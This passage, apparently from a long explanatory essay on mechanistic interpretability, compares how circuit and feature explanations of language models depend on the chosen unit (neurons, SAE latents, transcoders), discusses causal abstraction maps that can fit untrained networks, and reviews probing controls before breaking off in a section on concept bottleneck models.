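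The result is good evidence that some directions in these dictionaries aren't arbitrary. But the 70% of 4,096 directions that persist number fewer than 3,000, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so they provide little evidence about the other 98%. Embedding models may also differ from a language model's middle layers.

A model may also have no single dictionary that fits it, even if each of its features is an ordinary direction. For example, a model could have directions for a thousand animals, all within a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model would read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Other parts, which might deal with houses as well as animals, would read the size direction. The animal directions alone could reconstruct the activation perfectly, and so could the attribute directions alone. But an SAE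 can't include both sets at full strength, because their sum would be twice the activation. If it halves them, its latents no longer have the values that the rest of the model reads.

In the animal vocabulary, the lookup of elephant facts is one connection and anything that depends on size has a thousand small ones. In the attribute vocabulary, size is one connection and elephants need fifty. One can object that the model then has no separate idea of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, and that the attributes are the real units. A defender can answer that the bundle is still special, because parts of the model respond to exactly that combination, and a description that mentions only attributes makes those parts hard to find. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown how common such arrangements are. It does mean that a vocabulary can have perfect fidelity to the activations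 and still make half of the model's computations look complicated. (The model's own neurons, which are another basis for the same activity, can have this fault too.)

In practice, people choose one dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and keeping whichever suits the task. When they tested how well a single latent could predict known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the best size differed between datasets. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026), a study of models that outline tumours in brain scans, used 16 times as many latents as activations because smaller dictionaries gave broader and less interpretable features. It then treated the latents as the "atomic units" for comparing models, and reported that a model trained on adult patients and one trained on children shared 58.9% of them. That percentage depends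 on the dictionary size as well as on the models. With a larger dictionary, a shared "tumour edge" latent could split into several that appear in one model but not the other, and the models would appear to have less in common even though neither had changed.

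## A grammar circuit counted in neurons and in learned features

An SAE's dictionary describes the activity of one layer. To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to find its circuit, the units that produce it across all the layers. The number of units in the circuit depends heavily on what they choose as a unit.

A standard test case is subject-verb agreement. A language model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of unit on this task in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The four sentence templates come from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. The simplest is an article and a noun. Others put words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to ignore the nearer noun. Each template has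 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the noun that governs the verb is singular or plural.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. Arora and colleagues measure agreement by m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they run the model but replace the value of every candidate unit outside C with that unit's average over a dataset. This is mean ablation. If C produces the behaviour, m should hardly change, and they score this as faithfulness:

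$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) comes from the intact model, m(C) from the model with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) from the model with every candidate averaged. The opposite test averages the circuit and keeps the remaining units, written C̄:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

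A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Suppose m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the rest intact. Then the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05.

These scores measure only the choice between two forms of one verb. Whatever all the sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, is already in the averages and doesn't add to the circuit's size. Parts of the model that aren't candidates don't add to it either. Each layer of Llama has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. When the candidates are MLP neurons, the attention parts keep running and carry "plural" from "secretaries" to the verb's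 position, but they aren't counted.

Testing every possible circuit is out of the question, and even testing units one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Attribution methods estimate each unit's effect from gradients instead. Suppose a unit has the value v on one sentence of a pair and v′ on the other. Its score is

$$(v - v') \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

which is the change in the unit times the rate at which m responds to it. The researchers rank the units by this score, averaged over the training pairs, and take the top k as the circuit.

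The slope at a single point can be misleading. Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the input would be scored as irrelevant even though the output is not zero. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between v′ and v, but it takes ten backward passes through the model in this experiment.

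RelP (relevance patching) needs only one. It treats σ(x) as a fixed multiplier, equal to its value on this input. At x = −1.28 the multiplier is 0.22, so the score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is correct. RelP does the same with attention weights and with the denominators in normalisation. It also halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two quantities together, since otherwise it would count the product twice, once for each factor. These changes affect only the ranking, and Arora and colleagues still test the resulting circuit on the original model.

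### Activations and outputs

An MLP layer computes one activation per neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix to get the output it adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 activations and 4,096 output numbers. Earlier comparisons with SAEs often used the outputs as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that, at similar scores, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, and found the same factor in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

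They attribute the difference to the activations being a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives those particular units a special role. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, so if we replaced the activations with rotated mixtures of themselves before this step, the network would compute something else. The outputs are added to the residual stream, where we could rotate all the numbers, adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. An individual output number therefore has no reason to mean anything in particular. When one neuron switches on, it adds a direction to the residual stream, which usually changes nearly all of the 4,096 numbers at once. Describing a mechanism that involves a single activation can therefore require thousands of outputs.

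There are also 3.5 times as many activations as outputs to choose from, so naming each one takes log₂ 3.5, or 1.8, more bits. That increase is small compared with the hundredfold drop in the number of names. The attribution scores are consistent with the explanation. Arora and colleagues found that scores for activations have more extreme values than those for outputs, so a few units account for more of the effect. They also found that the important activations are spread through the model's depth, while the important outputs are mostly in the last two layers.

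With Integrated Gradients used to rank units, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. RelP closed the gap. With it, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is roughly the number of units SAE circuits need. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all, so part of the SAEs' earlier advantage came from Integrated Gradients ranking neurons poorly.

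When a neuron circuit and an SAE circuit have the same number of units, the neuron circuit has the shorter description once the vocabulary is included. Leaving out token positions, picking 200 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons takes about 2,500 bits. The SAEs in the comparison have eight latents for every residual-stream dimension, or about a million over 32 layers, and picking 200 of them takes about 2,750 bits. The SAEs also have to be trained, whereas the neurons are already part of the model. Counting encoders and decoders, one SAE per layer adds about 8.6 billion parameters, more than Llama has.

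For the same model and task, the size of "the agreement circuit" thus changes by a factor of a hundred with the choice of unit, and changes again with the attribution method. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) also reports that many neurons inside components that coarser methods had marked as important are irrelevant to the task. The method also affects which units are included. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with RelP and with EAP-IG, a method based on Integrated Gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.16 when the units were neurons and 0.23 when they were whole MLPs and attention heads. With EAP-IG alone, circuits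 of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so at that level the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

### One node for everything the SAE missed

To keep the model's behaviour intact in a circuit made of latents, researchers add the SAE's error e back to its reconstruction:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The error term e is a single node in the circuit. Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of letting SAE circuits include it whenever its attribution score was high enough. A circuit with 100 latents and one error node has a size of 101, but for Llama the error node stands for 4,096 numbers at one token in one layer, and nobody has explained what those numbers mean. Neuron circuits don't need an error node because the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly.

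*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the error has a lot of structure, so counting it as one node may be less fair than if it were random noise. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the paper predicted the error from the original activations with a linear map. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction of the error's size on each token explained 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

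The linearly predictable part suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn whole groups of directions. In the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. A new SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. They suspect that the remainder contains few features that a larger dictionary would learn. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost predictive performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

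In Li and Subramani's experiments with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share of the variance on their task prompts ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in layer 22. They computed this error on each input and held it fixed while they removed latents. This is a sensible way to isolate the latents' effect, but the model with a feature circuit removed still receives 2,304 uninterpreted numbers per token in each of 26 layers, or about 60,000 per token. Treating the error as a node counts it as one more word in the second term of the full cost, although it belongs in the third.

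### From an attribution graph to six boxes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to draw circuits for single prompts. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. For a given prompt, they build an attribution graph by freezing the attention patterns, adding error nodes so that the numbers match the original model's exactly, and computing how much each active feature contributes to each later one.

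Large feature dictionaries keep the graphs short. The largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Letting features write across layers also shortens the chains. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, transcoders for single layers gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This is much easier to read, but as Ameisen and colleagues point out, it can hide real steps. In the single-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

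Even so, a graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. An automatic pruning step keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the result depends on the pruning threshold. Completeness here is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for, so a score of 1 is perfect, which is not true of completeness in the agreement task.

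| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 27 makes the graph almost nine times smaller but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 42%. Quoting the number of nodes without the completeness leaves out this loss. Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds to balance coverage against readability and call them arbitrary.

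In the last step, researchers manually sort nodes with similar roles into groups called supernodes and draw each group as a box. The best-known example comes from a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram has boxes for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". It supports the view that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, rather than recalling a memorised answer for Dallas.

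Grouping features is often reasonable. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts may all matter only because the word starts with D. But drawing a group as one box can make it look like a single feature when the dictionary has no such feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the transcoder grew, much as latents split in larger SAEs. They say that grouping probably loses information. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a maths problem". The six boxes therefore have no fidelity score, which is fine for an illustration.

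Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They first excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many token positions. An automatic trace then found 257 other neurons with high attribution scores. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used.

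Finding the same boxes in Llama's neurons, with a different model and a different vocabulary, suggests that the Texas step is not an artefact of Anthropic's dictionary. But the researchers knew which six boxes to look for. Specifying which 23 of the 257 neurons to pick takes about 108 bits, and a large enough set of neuron descriptions will include some that mention Texas, capitals or states, regardless of how the model uses those neurons.

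The interventions are better evidence, because the descriptions can't affect their outcome. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor and looked at the model's answer. For five of the six groups, all but "state", the top answer changed in a way that fitted the label. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. They chose the factor for each group from a range between −4 and 4, which gave them some room to find an effect. They had less room in a test on all 50 questions in their dataset, where changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most questions.

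### Whether anyone can read the neurons

A circuit of 200 neurons is an explanation only if someone can say what the neurons do. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) prefer SAE features because neurons with several unrelated meanings make circuits dense and hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence for this, as transcoder features did much better than neurons on their automated measures of interpretability.

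Arora and colleagues reply that this was the wrong neuron baseline because it kept only neurons whose activations were above a threshold. They argue that a fair comparison would run the same gradient-based tracing on all neurons. This is a good response to the claim that neuron circuits are dense, and the agreement results support it, but it doesn't show that the neurons are readable.

Their own labels vary in quality. In a 500-neuron circuit for the template with "The secretaries near the cars", they found one neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages, as one would hope, but its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". In the Dallas circuit, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Neurons can also be active in two directions, and each direction needs its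 own description. For example, the neuron with the highest score just before the verb responds positively to the English "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. So 200 neurons may need 400 descriptions, which a count of units doesn't show.

Learned features have a similar problem, though probably a smaller one. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels exactly for two-digit addition, because they could run every problem. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as kinds of refusal.

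So the neuron circuit is simpler in the ways that can be counted, while the learned features are probably easier to connect to familiar ideas. Gauderis and colleagues treat the effort of making that connection as a separate part of complexity. The effort depends partly on who does it. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt's graph. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that grouping needs a more principled method.

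Language models may take over much of this work. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which a language model groups features or neurons by their descriptions. On questions like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the intermediate state on 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as people's on automated measures of interpretability. But a language model has already learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it might form a "Texas" group from weak hints. A random-vocabulary control could test for this by shuffling the descriptions among the neurons. If the pipeline still produced a "Texas" group, the group would have come from the annotating model.

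### The same task on different examples

A task's circuit should also be much the same from one example to the next, or a single list of units can't explain the task. And it should differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. For each task, such as addition, logic puzzles or science questions, they took 1,000 examples and found the top-scoring 10% of units for each example. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

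When the units were whole MLPs and attention heads, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's own circuit with EAP-IG. But it was hardly specific to the task, since removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were neurons, the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit, but it was much more specific. Removing it lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. Results with RelP were broadly similar.

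The unit counts for Gemma 2 2B help to explain this. The model has 234 heads and MLPs and 239,616 MLP neurons, and the SAEs that Li and Subramani used have 425,984 latents. The top 10% of heads and MLPs is about 24 units, which looks like a small circuit because each MLP counts as one unit, although it contains 9,216 neurons. For addition, nearly all 24 units are MLPs, and the whole model has only 26, so the circuit includes about nine-tenths of the model's MLP neurons. The selection is consistent because it leaves out few MLPs, and it isn't specific because any other task needs most of the same ones.

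SAE latents were as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent. On average, the task circuit covered 17% of an example's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. SAEs four times as large gave about the same consistency on three tasks, so feature splitting doesn't seem to explain the low consistency.

The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, with 226 latents on average against 2,242 neurons, and removing them did about as much damage. The counting rule accounts for much of this difference and the apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues. Most latents are inactive on any given example and get no score, and Li and Subramani took the top 10% of those with scores. Between 10,700 and 31,100 latents had scores on each example, so each list had about 1,070 to 3,110 latents. For neurons, they took 10% of all 239,616, which made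 the lists much longer, at about 24,000. Nobody checked whether a much shorter neuron list would have done the same damage. The latents also describe the whole residual stream, including what attention writes there, while the neurons cover only the MLPs. The result shows that a couple of hundred latents can matter a great deal to a task, but not that a neuron circuit has to be ten times larger.

The consistency test for Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits is easier, since the held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training ones. Their 200 neurons may explain agreement well in those templates but less well in ordinary prose, where the subject can be anywhere in the sentence.

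Li and Subramani allow that shared units may not be a fault of the method. A model might reuse general-purpose machinery for many tasks, and this machinery would be worth studying in its own right. But a list of shared units can miss the step that needs explaining. One of their tasks uses sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Ann gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Bob". In Gemma 2 2B, 256 latents each appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name change from sentence to sentence.

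## An untrained language model matched to an algorithm it never learned

A circuit lists the units that matter to a behaviour, but researchers still have to work out what those units compute. They can also start with a simple algorithm for a task and check whether the network runs it. The theory behind this check is causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of its internal state to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. The alignment map is the function that translates the network's states into the variables, and it is the vocabulary of this kind of explanation.

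In the indirect-object task, one of those that Li and Subramani used, a language model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. If the giver is the first person named, the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the giver is the second person named, as in this example, the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name.

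To test whether a network has this variable, researchers use an interchange intervention, which swaps in the variable's value from another input. Suppose the other sentence is "Ann and Bob met; Ann gave a book to", where the order is ABAB. In the algorithm, the names are still Mary and John but the order is now ABAB, so the answer changes to "John". In the network, the researchers take the hidden state **h** (the activations at some layer) for each sentence and translate both with the alignment map φ. They copy the coordinates that stand for the order from the second sentence into the first, translate back, and let the network finish:

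$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Ann}})_{\text{order}},\; \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Mary}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The network passes if its answer is now "John". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. Guessing between the two names gives 50%.

Nobody knows φ in advance, so the usual method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ by gradient descent until the answers after a swap match the algorithm's. Any φ that produces the right answers passes this test, however it produces them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if φ can be as complex as we like.

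### A map that does the algorithm's work

They prove that, under five assumptions, some φ matches any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
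- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads the network to give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, which has to agree with the algorithm's.

The proof builds φ using a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole input. Such a code exists because there are only countably many states to encode but uncountably many real numbers. The coordinate for the order of the names therefore determines the entire sentence, including that order.

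After a swap, one coordinate identifies the Ann sentence and the others identify the Mary sentence. No single input produces this combination, so we can choose what φ⁻¹ maps it to. We can identify both sentences from the coordinates, work out that the algorithm would output "John", and have φ⁻¹ return a state from which the network outputs "John". Because networks are continuous, every such state has uncountably many neighbours that produce the same output. We can therefore assign each combination its own state, which keeps φ reversible.

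So φ⁻¹ runs the algorithm, and the network only has to output the result. The explanation has one variable and perfect fidelity, and all the complexity is in the vocabulary. For 1,000 sentences there are 999,000 ordered pairs of different sentences, and φ⁻¹ has to send each pair's combination to a suitable state. A short program might do this, but it would have to contain the algorithm. A full explanation of how the network runs the algorithm would then include a copy of the algorithm that we supplied.

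### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find φ. Sutter and colleagues investigated both questions experimentally. In their main task, hierarchical equality, a network receives two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four numbers. It must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy and tried three kinds of map. The simplest assigns each variable to a set of neurons, the linear one rotates the activations before doing this, and the non-linear one is a reversible neural network.

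One candidate algorithm checks each pair for equality separately and then compares the two results. With linear maps, its accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network computes the two equalities early and no longer keeps them in a simple form by that layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the computation happens. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

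For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to all four. With random weights, the match was 100% accurate at every size. For the two smallest models, it was less accurate after full training than before it. They suggest that these models' states end up concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract what it needs. If so, the map depends on the network mainly for a usable record of the input.

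Simpler maps did become sufficient as the model trained. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own accuracy. The natural reading is that the trained network computes more of the algorithm itself, so φ has to compute less. On this evidence, a high score with a large map is weak evidence that the model has learned the algorithm, and the size of the smallest map that works is much more informative.

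The maps that people can train are much weaker than the ones in the theorem. A third algorithm for the equality task stores the whole first object as its variable. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for it, but accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map that was trained. With only 1,000 training examples, the non-linear map could fit them with over 99% accuracy. With 1.28 million, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples. So although the theorem covers any algorithm, only some are this easy to fake in practice.

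### Whether the maps were overfitting

The untrained models scored 100% on new test sentences for the indirect-object task, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in the sentences used to train the maps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one was reasonably accurate.

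This is the most informative result in the paper, although it comes from one model size and one task. An untrained network turns each name into an arbitrary pattern, so φ probably has to learn the names one at a time. A trained network seems to represent the order of the names independently of which names they are, and φ can use that for names it hasn't learned. The 100% figure therefore depends on a test that reused the names.

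Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply along these lines. They accept the theorem and connect it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if we may map physical states to computational ones however we like, claims that an object performs some computation become trivial. Geiger and colleagues still want to count any such map as an implementation, because it gives us control over the network. But the map may lack explanatory value, which they think lies in predicting behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, we can expect her to solve it with arrows too. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives us no basis for such an expectation.

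It seems that an untrained language model can be matched to an algorithm it never learned, which makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim on its own. Anyone who makes it also has to say how far the map between network and algorithm carries over to other inputs, which can be tested with new names, for example.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

A simple map may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated form, but a complex map may compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Most researchers avoid it by allowing only linear maps.

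Some evidence supports this choice. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use one of two algorithms for a logic task, so they knew which one it used. With linear maps, that algorithm got perfect accuracy and the other got about 75%. When they trained the network on the other algorithm instead, the one it hadn't learned got about 65%. Non-linear maps removed nearly all of the difference. But the training had forced the network to keep each variable in its own set of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. The experiment shows that linear maps can find variables stored linearly, but not how often networks store them that way.

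Geiger and colleagues mention some small recurrent networks that store variables non-linearly. These networks memorise a sequence of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and encoding its position in the size of the activation. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the searches they list assumed linear maps from the start.

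Even a linear map provides a large vocabulary. Pythia 410M has 1,024 activations per token at each layer, and the experiments used half of those dimensions to locate a single yes-or-no variable. Choosing a 512-dimensional subspace out of 1,024 dimensions involves 512 × 512, or 262,144, adjustable numbers.

Linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a grammar rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia 1B doesn't follow this rule, yet they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's "gender" value strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs.

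A toy example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let g be the subject's gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n control the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1, and the model never uses g to choose a verb. Now take the reversible linear map

$$(g,\, n) \;\mapsto\; (g,\; 2g - n)$$

For "the man", this gives (−1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate with the value for "the woman" gives (1, −1). This translates back to n = 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, which makes the verb plural even though only the map links gender to the verb.

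Nobody would believe the gender rule, but the same thing can happen with a plausible variable. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that models adding two-digit numbers have a variable for carrying the one. Rotations couldn't find it in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a rotation plus a further linear change to just two coordinates, and the swaps then worked well. But deleting those two dimensions only reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. With the same kind of map, they could also make the carry value shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no account of carrying would predict. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the deletion test isn't conclusive by itself.)

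Both these maps worked on held-out prompts, so new examples of the same kind don't always expose a bad map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest also looking at the geometry. They moved the state around the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

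### Controls from earlier work on probes

Researchers had the same argument a few years earlier about probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A powerful probe might learn the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe again on a control task, in which each word has a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives their measure as

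$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Untrained networks can serve as the control for alignment maps. When the training and test data share names, the eight-layer map for Pythia 410M has a selectivity of about zero, because it scores nearly 100% on both the trained and the untrained model. When the test data uses new names, the non-linear map works only on the trained model, so its selectivity is high. Whether a map passes this control therefore depends on how the researchers split the data.

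Random labels are also a flawed baseline because the same word always has the same label, so activations that identify the word already carry information about the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Untrained networks aren't an empty baseline either, since they preserve their input.

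More recent controls target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore includes control probes whose labels were shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

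For SAEs, the corresponding control is to train one on a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar automated interpretability scores whether or not the underlying model was trained. This is likely because an untrained transformer's activations still carry information about the current word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label. A good automated score for a latent's label is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the feature, though the score may still help choose between two labels for the same latent.

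### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass these controls. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal test on the same network. The same algorithm could also match different parts of one network.

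Learned dictionaries vary in a similar way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features, far below the 94% match that Leask and colleagues found between two equal-sized SAEs on GPT-2. The type of SAE may explain part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with a penalty on the summed strength of their latents were more stable than SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active.

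Better interventions can rule out some of the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by also intervening on single components. When they disable only the first pathway, the network still answers correctly, which a circuit with only that pathway can't explain. Disabling only the second pathway rules out the other circuit in the same way, so the explanation has to include both pathways.

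## An image classifier explained with random dictionary phrases

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) are in plain English. If the model classifies a photograph as a cat because the photograph scored high for "pointed ears" and "whisker pads", the explanation seems to need no interpretation. The first CBMs learned such concepts from images that people had labelled concept by concept, which is expensive. Newer ones often get the scores from a vision-language model, which can compare an image with any phrase, even a meaningless one. Researchers can therefore replace the concepts with random phrases and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

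### From phrases to a class

The usual vision-language model for this is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. After training on captioned images, the vectors for a picture of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" point in similar directions. Most of the results below use a version of CLIP whose vectors have 512 numbers each. A concept's score for an image is the similarity between the concept's text vector and the image's vector, usually their dot product after scaling both to length one. A linear layer turns the scores into a logit for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

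Write the image's vector as a row z of d numbers. Stack the R phrase vectors into a matrix C with one row per phrase, and put the weights into a matrix W with one column per class. The scores are zCᵀ, and the logits are

$$(zC^\top)W = z(C^\top W)$$

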